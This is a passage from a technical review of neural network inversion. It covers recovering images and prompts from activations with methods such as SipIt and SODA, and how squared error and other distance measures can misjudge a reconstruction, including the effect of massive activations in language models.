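averaged over many examples, where F is the network to invert, y is the target and zₜ is the point after t steps. Early points count as well as late ones, so θ learns to give a good input even near the start of a search.

The layer (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) with target (1, 0) shows how such a mapping can help or hurt. A search over x that starts at a negative value and takes small steps stalls at zero. If x = |z| and the search is over z instead, every starting z except 0 leads to the match at x = 1. But the same mapping makes the target (0, 1) unreachable, because its only match is x = −1. A mapping that suits the inputs it was trained on can likewise make other inputs unreachable.

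Liu and colleagues tested the method on StyleGAN, a network that generates images from a list of numbers, by searching for the list that reproduces a given picture. With a mapping trained on faces, two steps of search did at least as well as 20 steps without it. After 2,000 steps, the final loss with the mapping was still 15 per cent lower than that of the ordinary search on new faces and 10 per cent lower on pictures of cats. The ordinary search had therefore stopped at worse points or was still moving slowly, which could not have been seen from its loss alone.

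They also plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the search space. The ordinary loss had sharp spikes, while the loss with the mapping was smoother. A slice can miss obstacles in other directions, so the lower final losses are better evidence than the plots.

Liu and colleagues say that even an untrained, random mapping consistently beat no mapping, but their results show this in only three of four comparisons. In the fourth, on faces after 200 steps, the loss was 2.72 with the random mapping, 2.57 with the ordinary search and 1.96 with the trained mapping. Training took between an hour and a day on four graphics processors, depending on the task. The learned mapping is also another network, so its own biases can appear in the picture when someone uses it to see what a classifier layer keeps.

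A good starting point can help even when the variable being optimised stays the same. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, invert a network one layer at a time, from the output back. The search for each layer starts from a random input, and the input it finds becomes the target for the layer before. A single layer has a simpler loss than the whole network, so these searches converge quickly. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the method ends with a search through the full network, starting from the image it has built.

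For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the final search took 600 steps after a 200-step layer-by-layer phase, while the comparison method took 3,400 full-network steps from a random start. With the same loss and settings, searches that started from the layer-by-layer image reached a much lower final loss than searches that started from noise. Tong and colleagues wanted synthetic training images, so they did not test whether the method recovers a particular photograph. They also kept the average and spread of each layer's inputs close to their values on real data, which makes those statistics part of the prior.

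### Recovering text from hidden states

Text is a cleaner test of the search than photographs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model of the kind they study almost surely gives different activations to different prompts, so a recovered prompt is either right or wrong. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026) tests gradient descent on this problem with GPT-2 small. The target is the model's last-layer activations, often called hidden states, at every position in the prompt.

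GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the activations at position t depend only on the tokens up to t. The search can therefore recover one token at a time:

1. Start with a vector of 768 numbers, the size of GPT-2's embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens inside the model).
2. Place it after the tokens already recovered, run the model, and compute the mean squared error between the activations at this position and the target.
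3. Adjust the vector with Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each number.
4. Stop when the error falls below 0.0001 or after K steps.
5. List the C tokens whose embeddings are closest to the vector, and run the model on each in turn, starting with the closest. Keep the first one that reproduces the target.
6. If none does, keep the closest token anyway and move on.

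Adam on its own was unstable, with an early jump in the loss that could disrupt the search. Limiting the size of the gradient and gradually reducing the step size removed the jump. Starting from the embedding of a random token, or from all zeros, worked better than starting from Gaussian noise, which the study attributes to both being on or near the region that real embeddings occupy. These two starting points gave results of similar quality, and the largest runs used zeros.

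The study tested ten-token prompts from C4, a collection of web text. With K = 1,000 and C = 2,000, the search recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 prompts exactly. With K = 2,000 and C = 10,000, it recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 prompts. An exact match requires all ten tokens to be right, so these figures correspond to average success rates of about 96 and 99.7 per cent for each token, given that the earlier ones are correct.

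The study attributes the gain mainly to the longer list of candidates, but the number of steps changed too. With the list fixed at 2,000 candidates, doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 had already raised exact recovery to about 84 per cent, so the extra steps account for a good part of the improvement.

For some tokens, more steps did not help. In a test with 2,000 steps, the study tracked how many tokens were closer to the search vector than the correct one. The correct token was typically the closest well before step 300 for the 443 tokens that the search got right, but typically never became the closest for the 26 it got wrong. A longer list of candidates can still recover such a token, because the search checks each candidate against the target. But a list of 10,000 covers about a fifth of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so at that setting the method relies partly on trying tokens out.

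Most of the search's errors were on very common words. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, and the most frequent were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens have many close neighbours, so a small error in the vector is enough to select the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms have fewer close neighbours, and the search usually recovered them.

The search sometimes chose the wrong token even when the vector reached a low loss. The theorem covers only real tokens. Among arbitrary vectors, the loss can be almost flat around the right answer, and a vector can nearly match the target without being close to the correct token.

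Running the chosen token through the model shows whether it is correct. When the search recovered a prompt exactly, the error summed over all positions stayed around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the sum jumped and kept rising because every later position depended on the mistake. By the end of the prompt, the sums for exact and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude, so the loss is enough to detect a failed recovery without the original text. This check doesn't work for photographs, because a different photograph could produce exactly the same activations.

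### SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts with an algorithm called SipIt, which also works from left to right but tests real tokens throughout the search. At each position, it takes a gradient step on a continuous vector, finds the nearest token it has not yet tried, and runs the model on that token. If the activations match the target within a small tolerance, it keeps the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise, it rules out that token and repeats the process.

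The gradient only decides the order in which SipIt tries tokens. A poor local minimum can therefore slow the algorithm down but cannot make it accept a wrong answer if the tolerance is small enough. In the worst case, it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, or about a million tests for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates some noise in the target. The correct token is still the closest match if the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the activations that any two possible next tokens would produce. For instance, if three candidate tokens gave activations of 0, 1 and 3, the smallest distance would be 1, so noise below 0.5 could not make a wrong token the closest match.

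On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, some of them random sequences, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order, without the gradient, also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds, about 140 times as long. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method for finding prompts that produce a desired result, recovered none of the prompts.

SipIt also worked on two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each prompt token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

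The July 2026 study compared its own method with SipIt on the same 100 prompts from C4:

| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous search, K = 1,000, C = 2,000 | 73% | 17.8 seconds |
| Continuous search, K = 2,000, C = 10,000 | 96% | 30.6 seconds |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 seconds |

According to the study, how often a method checks real tokens matters more here than the shape of the loss. SipIt can stop as soon as it tests the right token, while the continuous search may keep refining a vector whose nearest token is already correct. The continuous search is slower, but researchers can follow the vector's progress and see where it goes wrong.

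### When only the output is available

Both methods need the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the activations at the last position alone determine the prompt in principle, but leave recovering it efficiently to future work. With less information, a search has to find all the tokens at once, and local minima become a serious problem again. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier searches on deep language-model activations got stuck in local minima, and uses a two-phase search to avoid this.

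*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompt that produced a model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. Its algorithm, SODA, represents each unknown token as a weighted mixture of the vocabulary and starts with equal weights. It regularly checks whether the highest-weighted tokens reproduce the logits exactly, and every prompt that passed this check was correct. To escape local minima, SODA periodically clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients and, less often, restarts from random weights.

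The table gives the percentage of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly, with up to 100,000 steps each:

| Model | 1 token | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100 | 99.4 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 99.9 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100 | 74.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Recovery fell steeply with length, although the correct prompt always has a loss of zero.

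Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA could use on prompts shorter than four tokens. It recovered 99.9 per cent of the prompts from all 50,257 scores for a single output token, but only 16.7 per cent from the text of 100 output tokens without scores. Different prompts often lead a model to write the same text, so a search can match the text perfectly and still return the wrong prompt. The long prompts failed because the search did not reach a loss of zero, even with the scores available.

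## What squared error between activations measures and misses

A perfect search still finds only the input that scores best under the chosen loss. Most inversions use the squared distance between the activations, which adds up the squared errors of the individual units:

‖d‖² = d₁² + d₂² + …, where d = Φ(x) − Φ₀

In squared error, an error of 1 counts the same in every unit, whether the unit usually ranges over thousands or over hundredths. Each unit's error is squared and added separately, so the sum doesn't reflect whether two units normally rise and fall together. The loss depends only on the length of d, the difference between the two activation vectors, so an error that changes the network's output increases the loss no more than an equally long one that later layers discard.

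The input with the smallest squared error is the one most likely to have produced the target if the target is the true activations plus Gaussian noise that is independent across units and has the same spread σ in each. The probability density of an error d is then proportional to exp(−‖d‖²/2σ²), which is largest when the squared error is smallest. In an ordinary inversion, however, the target contains no noise. The mismatch comes from the search and the prior, and there is no reason to expect it to be independent across units or to have the same spread in each.

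### One large activation and a hundred small ones

The normalised squared error can be small even when a candidate input fails to reproduce most of the target's activations. Suppose the target has 101 activations, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1, and the candidate reproduces the large one exactly but gives zero for the other hundred. The squared error is 100 and the target's squared length is 10,100, so the normalised error is 0.0099. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions stopped at errors ten to twenty times as large. The cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way, is 0.995.

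Dividing each activation by its standard deviation over many photographs makes the candidate's missing activations count in the error. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 for the first unit and 1 for each of the others. After the division, the target is a list of 101 ones, and the candidate is a single 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The normalised error is now 0.99 and the cosine similarity is 0.10.

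Scaling makes the score less accurate if the large activation is how the network recognises a dog and the small ones are noise. Whether to scale therefore depends on what the units do, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

### Other ways to score a match

Papers that report a "normalised squared error" do not all divide by the same quantity. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide by the squared length of the target. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, divides by the variance of the activations around their mean, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from always guessing the mean activation. The two measures differ greatly when the mean is large relative to the standard deviation. If every unit averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, guessing the mean gives an error of 1 when dividing by the variance but only about 0.01 when dividing by the squared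 length.

The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is the length-normalised error on another scale, −10 log₁₀ of it.

Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, ignores the lengths of the two vectors. It equals half the squared error between them after both are rescaled to length 1. Ignoring length makes sense if the rest of the network ignores it too, which is partly true of most current language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how each block in these models rescales the vector it reads to a fixed length. But the block then adds its output to the unscaled vector, so the vector's length still affects how much that output counts.

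Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation. It subtracts each vector's average before comparing directions, so adding the same constant to every unit does not change the distance. In the example, the target is a constant 1 with a spike of 99 on top and the candidate is a constant 0 with a spike of 100, so their correlation is exactly 1.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the activations. If the largest of 101 activations is 100, it counts as the highest, however far it exceeds the others. Small changes to the input mostly don't change the order, so the slope of the correlation is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot optimise it. Researchers can still use it to check the result afterwards, as Feather and colleagues did for their metamers.

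The table gives the scores for the example, and for a variant in which half of the small activations are −1 instead of 1.

| Measure | Small activations all 1 | Half 1, half −1 | Differences it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | Those in units with small activations |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 20 decibels | 20 decibels | The same |
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.995 | Those, and overall length |
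| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.995 | Those, length and a constant shift |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.20 | Any that keep the order |
| Squared error after dividing by spread | 0.99 | 0.99 | Those in units that vary a lot |

Dividing by spread still treats the units as unrelated. The whitened distance, also called the Mahalanobis distance, takes their correlations into account. Its square is

dᵀΣ⁻¹d

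where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of how much each pair of units varies together over many inputs. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An error of (1, 1) moves them together, as real inputs do, and an error of (1, −1) moves them apart, which real inputs rarely do. Both have a squared error of 2. Their squared whitened distances are about 1.05 and 20.

Whitening has the opposite weakness to plain squared error, because it gives a very large weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, even if that variation is only noise. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened activations before passing them to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features in a large learned dictionary. Simple classifiers then identified concepts from the features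 more accurately (81 per cent against 76 for one type of autoencoder), but the share of variance explained fell from 0.81 to 0.77. They suggest that the method may use part of its capacity on noisy directions. They undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so the experiment tests whitened coordinates, much like preconditioning, and is weaker evidence about a whitened loss.

### Very large activations in real networks

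The target with one huge value resembles the activations transformers produce. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, the four largest had magnitudes of about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median of the roughly 40,000 activations was 0.2. The published figures imply that these four account for at least 96 per cent of the state's squared length. A candidate that matched these four and was zero everywhere else would have a normalised error below 0.04.

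Nearly any prompt reproduces these large values, which sit in two fixed units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. With this spread, two unrelated prompts would typically differ by a normalised error of about 0.006 in those two activations.

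Setting the four large activations to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69 to 37 per cent and destroyed its ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values changed nothing. They work as built-in constants that the model needs, though they carry almost no information about the input. Squared error still rewards an inversion heavily for matching them.

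Switching to cosine distance does not help, because the direction is also nearly constant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B, tokens with massive activations have hidden states that point in almost the same direction whatever the input. The effect is confined to the middle of the network because, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, one or two early blocks add the large values and a few late blocks cancel them. Searches that target the last layer, as the GPT-2 prompt-recovery experiments did, should largely avoid the problem.

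In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much a good score can hide. They split the activations into the single direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component, and everything else. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the total is

total = w · (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere)

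The autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so almost all of their error lies outside it. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the fraction of the remaining variance they missed is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 0.999, the autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

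Image models have the same problem. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, one direction accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the activations for image patches. The unexplained fraction of the variance was 0.013 overall but 0.343 outside that direction. An inversion of this layer could reach a similarly low overall error while matching little of what varies from patch to patch.

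Delisle and Tan compared two remedies on Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39 per cent but more than doubled the total error. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside it by 38 per cent and also reduced the total error. Leaving out the first token can also work in some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

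An average error can also hide which inputs were reconstructed badly. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard sparse autoencoder with one that scores features by cosine similarity. Both explained the same share of the variance overall, but the standard one failed on the tokens with the longest activation vectors. Only 13.4 per cent of the standard autoencoder's features responded mainly to the direction of the activations, while the rest mostly tracked their length.

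### Equal errors, unequal effects

Even when no single coordinate dominates, the size of an error can also be a poor guide to how much it changes a model's predictions. Researchers found that replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for the reason. On about 2 million tokens of web text, they moved activations in the middle of GPT-2 small by set distances in various directions. They measured the resulting change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The usual random baseline spreads its error evenly over all directions. They instead used the difference between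 two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Errors in these directions changed the predictions more than the usual baseline did, and at the layer they studied most closely, the autoencoder's errors changed the predictions no more than these did. At other layers, the gap between the autoencoder's errors and the new baseline varied.

So the autoencoder's errors are not uniquely harmful. Because evenly spread noise is unusually harmless, comparing an activation error with random noise of the same size can make the error look unusually harmful.

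*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model is also more sensitive to moves towards another real activation than to moves in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim urge caution with this kind of test because a move towards another activation also subtracts part of the original one, which alone has a large effect. When they removed the subtraction, directions built from real activations had almost the same effect as directions that shared only their covariance.

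The errors are not random either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activation. In *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a follow-up on Google's Gemma-2 2B, removing the error terms from a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects destroyed its performance. Adding back a narrow group of features in later layers restored the performance.

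A large error can also be harmless. Some autoencoders learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving along the errors of these autoencoders hardly changed GPT-2's output until the distance reached about 50. For comparison, two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart. A later design called *ScopeSAE* (2026) had a normalised error of 0.24, against 0.13 for a standard autoencoder, yet its reconstructions made the model give more probability to the correct next token. The proposed explanation is that it discards a part of the activation that does not serve prediction. Its KL divergence from the original model was also about 4.5 times that of the standard autoencoder, so a large change in the output need not make predictions worse.

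#### Measuring distance by the output

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, set out a distance that counts an activation error by how much it changes the model's predictions, although they did not use it in their experiments. For a small error d, the KL divergence is approximately

½ dᵀ Jᵀ S J d

J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activations. S is a matrix computed from the predicted probabilities and measures how much those probabilities change when the scores change.

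For example, suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the network's score for "dog" is 10a₁, while its score for "cat" is always 0. At a₁ = 0 the network gives the two equal probability. An error of 0.1 in a₁ then gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 between the network's outputs. An error of 5 in a₂ gives a KL divergence of zero, although its squared length is 2,500 times as large. The effect of an error also depends on the network's current prediction. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 99 per cent, the same error of 0.1 in a₁ has about one twenty-fifth of the effect.

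According to *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), two activations that lead to the same predictions should count as equivalent, however far apart they are. That rule is reasonable for steering, which means editing a model's activations to change its behaviour, but it is often wrong for inversion. A layer might record the colour of a photograph's background even though the classifier never uses it. A search that scored only the output could change the colour freely, and the picture would suggest that the layer had lost it. Output distance measures what the rest of the network does with a layer, so a researcher who wants to find out what the layer has kept has to include activations that the rest of the network does not use.

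### Recovering images from heavily perturbed activations

Onoo and colleagues tested how far activations can move before an inversion stops recovering the original input. They define a layer's representation of an image as the set of all activation vectors from which the image can be read out, rather than the single vector the image produces. They chose this definition partly because it also covers illusions and dreams, in which brain activity represents something that did not cause it.

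For images, one test ran as follows:

1. Record the activations of a photograph at one layer.
2. Add Gaussian noise to every activation, with enough spread to put the result at a chosen correlation distance from the original. They used ten levels, from 0.1 to 0.99.
3. Invert the noisy activations for 10,000 steps, minimising the squared error.
4. Count the photograph as recovered if the new image is within a correlation distance of 0.1 of it, measured over pixels.

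The "representation size" is the largest activation distance at which recovery still succeeds. For text, recovery succeeded if fewer than 30 per cent of the tokens were wrong.

The experiment used 64 photographs and VGG19, a convolutional classifier with 16 convolutional layers. In the lower layers, the recovered images were within the 0.1 threshold even after noise had moved the activations by a correlation distance of 0.7. By the formula used to set the noise, its variance is about ten times that of the activations. Replacing every activation with the vector's average would produce only a tenth as much squared error.

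The table shows the average representation sizes, with the number of activations that each layer has for every number in the input.

| Space perturbed | Activations per input number | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (no classifier) | 1 | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first layer of block 1 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Block 2 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Block 3 | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| Block 4 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Block 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

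The ratios suggest why the noise does so little harm. Suppose a layer copies a single input number, 1, into 100 units, and each copy then receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The squared error between the noisy and true activations is about 100, as large as the squared length of the true activations. But the input that best fits the noisy copies in squared error is their average, which is off by only about 0.1. Onoo and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on a toy model in which 100 units with overlapping, bell-shaped responses encode a position on a line. They found that layers with more activations tended to have larger representation sizes across the vision models, although the trend weakened in deep layers. They found no such trend in the language models.

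A large activation error therefore does not necessarily mean that information about the input is lost. This result holds for noise that is independent in every unit, the case where squared error is the right loss. In the copying example, adding 1 to all 100 units also gives a squared error of 100, but the search then returns 2 instead of 1. Likewise, if someone moved the target to the activations of another photograph, nothing would lead a successful search to return the first one.

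The experiment also shows that a large final loss indicates a failed inversion only when the target comes unaltered from a real input. A noisy target is generally not the activation vector of any image, so the loss cannot reach zero. In the copying example, about 99 of the 100 units of squared error remain after the best possible search.

Part of the robustness comes from the prior. Onoo and colleagues generated each image with an untrained network whose structure suppresses fine noise. To check the prior's contribution, they added noise directly to the pixels, with no classifier involved, and still got a representation size of 0.32. The sizes for the first three blocks of VGG19 are far above that. Block 4 is not clearly above it, since its sizes varied by 0.30 between images, and block 5 is below it. They also repeated the inversions by optimising the pixels directly and report that the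 findings hold.

Correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes than misclassified ones, especially in later layers, and images of random noise had a size of zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues link the size to how well the model has learned to handle an image. The comparison used only eight photographs of each kind and four noise images. The prior may also contribute to the zero for noise images, because it makes it hard for the search to produce noise.

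DINOv2 behaved like VGG19 in its lower and middle layers, and so did CLIP in its lower layers, but many of the CLIP reconstructions were unstable and came out as a single flat colour. In language models, the search recovered text almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and one version of OPT at distances of up to 0.7, but did worse on GPT-2. For one text in BERT's first layer, it recovered every token at a distance of 0.4 but got 57 per cent wrong at 0.8. In a deep layer, it got 15 per cent of the same text's tokens wrong with no noise and only 6 per cent wrong at a distance of 0.2. Noise does not add information, so the extra errors without noise must come from the search.

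### How small an error has to be

Squared error is easy to optimise because its gradient shrinks smoothly as the match improves. When it is exactly zero, every activation equals its target, so every other score is perfect too, however the units are weighted. Most alternatives don't guarantee this, since activations can differ from their targets even when the cosine or rank correlation is 1 or the output is identical.

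Real searches stop before the error reaches zero, so the weights matter again. The normalised error still guarantees that no single unit is off by more than the square root of the total squared error. In the example with 101 activations, a normalised error of 0.0099 could mean losing a hundred of them. A normalised error of 0.0001 means a total squared error of about 1, so at most one of the small activations can be entirely lost. If the error is spread evenly, each activation is off by a tenth.

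By the same reasoning, the error for the LLaMA2-7B state described above must fall to about 4 parts in a billion before one can be sure of a typical activation of 0.2. Half-precision arithmetic is too coarse for that, since near 2,622 it can represent only even numbers. Layers with massive activations need a separate score for the rest of their activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi give a version of their loss that applies a mask of ones and zeros to both the mismatch and the target, which limits the comparison to chosen units. A researcher could use it to leave out the few units with massive activations.

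An error also has to be compared with differences between inputs in the data. Feather and colleagues compared theirs with the mismatch between random pairs of inputs, which shows only that a match is better than chance. A stricter test compares the error with the difference between two inputs that the researcher wants to tell apart. A match is certain to be closer to its target than to the other input if its distance from the target is less than half the distance between the two, a condition that Nikolaou and colleagues use for noisy activations. Because the normalised error is squared, it must be less than a quarter of the error between the two inputs to give this guarantee. An inversion with an error of 0.15, typical of Mahendran and Vedaldi's, is therefore certain to be closer to its own photograph than to another only if the normalised error between the two photographs' activations is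 more than 0.6. Two photographs of the same dog in slightly different poses may well differ by less, in which case the inversion cannot establish which pose the layer recorded.

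## What squared error between images rewards

A researcher can train a second network to turn activations back into images instead of searching for a new input every time. The training data are photographs paired with the activations they produce in the network under study. The usual loss is the squared difference between the pixels of the second network's output and those of the photograph. This loss does not measure whether the output would produce the same activations.

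Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate inverse network for each layer of AlexNet. To invert the last layer, the network passes the 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as a 4 × 4 grid. Five more layers each double the grid's width and height, producing an image 128 pixels square. After training, reconstructing one image takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The method also works when the representation has no usable gradient, as with local binary patterns, which record only whether the pixels around each point are brighter than it.

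### The average of all matching images

Suppose a layer gives the same activations to many photographs. The inverse network receives only the activations, so it must return the same output a for all of them. Let m be the average of those photographs, with common ones counting for more than rare ones. The expected squared error of a then splits in two:

E‖x − a‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − a‖²

The cross term disappears because the differences x − m average to zero. The first remaining term does not depend on a, and the second is zero only when a equals m. The best output is therefore m, the average of all the photographs that share the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image.

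For example, take a row of four pixels in which 0 is black and 1 is white. The rows (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1) contain the same edge one pixel apart. Suppose they are equally likely and give the same activations. Guessing either one is right half the time. The other half, one of the four pixels is off by 1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The expected error is therefore 0.125. The blurred row (0, 0.5, 1, 1) is off by 0.5 in one pixel in either case, so its mean squared error is always 0.0625.

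The total error is on average twice the minimum whenever a network draws its answer at random from the photographs that fit, because ‖m − a‖² then averages E‖x − m‖². Squared error therefore favours the blurred mean m, which never occurs as a photograph, over a sharp picture that might be right.

The blurred row may not match the activations either. Suppose the layer passes on the first, third and fourth pixels unchanged and replaces the second with its distance from 0.5, which two ReLU units can compute. Both sharp rows then give the activations (0, 0.5, 1, 1), and the blurred row gives (0, 0, 1, 1). This cannot happen with a single ReLU layer, because the inputs that give the same activations form a convex set.

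An average also doesn't show whether the activations determine that a pixel is grey or leave open whether it is black or white. Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem, because the best answer is then the median of each pixel taken separately. If the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally likely, each pixel is black two times in three, so the median row is entirely black even though every possible row has one white pixel.

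Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *VFMF*, measured how much averaging worsens predictions in a related task, predicting the future DINOv2 activations of a video. One frame of simulated moving objects doesn't show how fast each object is moving. A network trained with squared error located the foreground objects with an overlap score of 5 per cent. A network that samples possible futures scored 48 per cent with the best of its 64 samples, but averaging the samples first reduced the score to 7 per cent. Picking the best sample requires knowing the right answer, so 48 per cent overstates how well the method works, but the derivation does predict the drop after averaging.

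### What the inverse networks recovered from AlexNet

The images that Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered from AlexNet's convolutional layers look like the originals but lose more fine detail the deeper the layer. Those from the fully connected layers are blurry, but they keep the colours and the rough positions of large objects, even when recovered from only the 1,000 class scores.

Given the class scores for a photograph of a red apple recoloured green and blue, the inverse network could recover the colour. Most of the information about the picture was in the small scores, and the five largest mattered little. In a 4,096-unit layer, replacing every nonzero activation with the same constant hardly changed the reconstruction, so almost all the information was in which units were active. A loss on activations dominated by a few large values could easily miss the information in both the small scores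 and the pattern of active units.

These results are compatible with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose reconstructions from the same layers lost colour and position. Their search may return any image with roughly the right activations, while an inverse network returns what photographs with those activations usually look like. The activations can therefore be enough to predict a photograph's colours even if images with other colours would produce roughly the same activations.

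Dosovitskiy and Brox treated blur in the reconstructions as a measure of AlexNet's invariance. To check that their inverse networks were not too weak, they trained the same architecture again while also letting AlexNet's weights change. The reconstructions from the last convolutional layer became almost perfect, so most of the original blur came from the detail AlexNet had learned to discard.

Sharp or correct details, however, need not come from the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted HOG, a hand-designed description of edges, which they computed from greyscale pictures. The inverse network still coloured grass, sky and sea, usually correctly, because it had learned their typical colours in training. Elsewhere it left areas grey or chose the wrong colour.

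### Adding activations and realism to the loss

In their next paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the loss to avoid blur. They illustrate the problem with a pattern of black and white stripes. If a network returns the same stripes shifted by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong by 1. A plain grey image is wrong by only 0.5 everywhere, so it is half as far from the original, although it contains no stripes.

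The new loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

L = λ₁‖C(G(φ)) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(G(φ)) + λ₃‖G(φ) − x‖²

G is the inverse network and φ is the activations it receives. The comparator C is a fixed network whose activations for G's output should match those for the original image. The discriminator D is trained alongside G to tell real photographs from G's outputs, and the second term is small when D classifies an output as a photograph. The last term is the old pixel error.

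Training with the pixel term alone gave blurred images. Adding only the discriminator made them sharp, but the objects in them were not the ones in the photograph, because any realistic image that roughly matches the blurred one has a low loss. Removing only the discriminator from the full loss made the images noisy. The method still worked well without the pixel term, but training was less stable and the images had artefacts at their borders.

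The table compares inversions of AlexNet. Each error is a distance divided by the average distance between two test images, so an error of 100 per cent is as bad as returning another photograph at random.

| Layer | Search of Mahendran and Vedaldi: pixels / activations | Inverse network, pixel loss: pixels | Inverse network, combined loss: pixels / activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 71 / 19 | 35 | 43 / 37 |
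| First 4,096-unit | 80 / 19 | 51 | 55 / 48 |
| Second 4,096-unit | 82 / 16 | 56 | 61 / 45 |
| Class scores | 84 / 9 | 58 | 63 / 29 |

An inverse network that always returned the average photograph would have a pixel error of about 71 per cent, because the squared distance between two random photographs is on average twice the squared distance from one photograph to the mean. By this measure, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions are no better than the average photograph, although they match the activations far better than the other reconstructions do.

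Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the newer architecture with the pixel loss alone on the first 4,096-unit layer. It had the lowest pixel error for that layer, 46 per cent, and the highest activation error, 79 per cent. This is the same effect as in the blurred-row example, but on real photographs. When they repeatedly fed the output back through AlexNet and inverted the resulting activations, the images quickly drifted away from the original. With the combined loss, the images changed little over several rounds.

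Errors that the comparator does not detect remain in the result. In a separate image-compression experiment, one comparator had learned to ignore colour changes, and the reconstructions did not keep the exact colours. With AlexNet as comparator, fine details such as petals came out wrong, perhaps because its first layer moves across the image in steps of four pixels.

### Perceptual measures and their circularity

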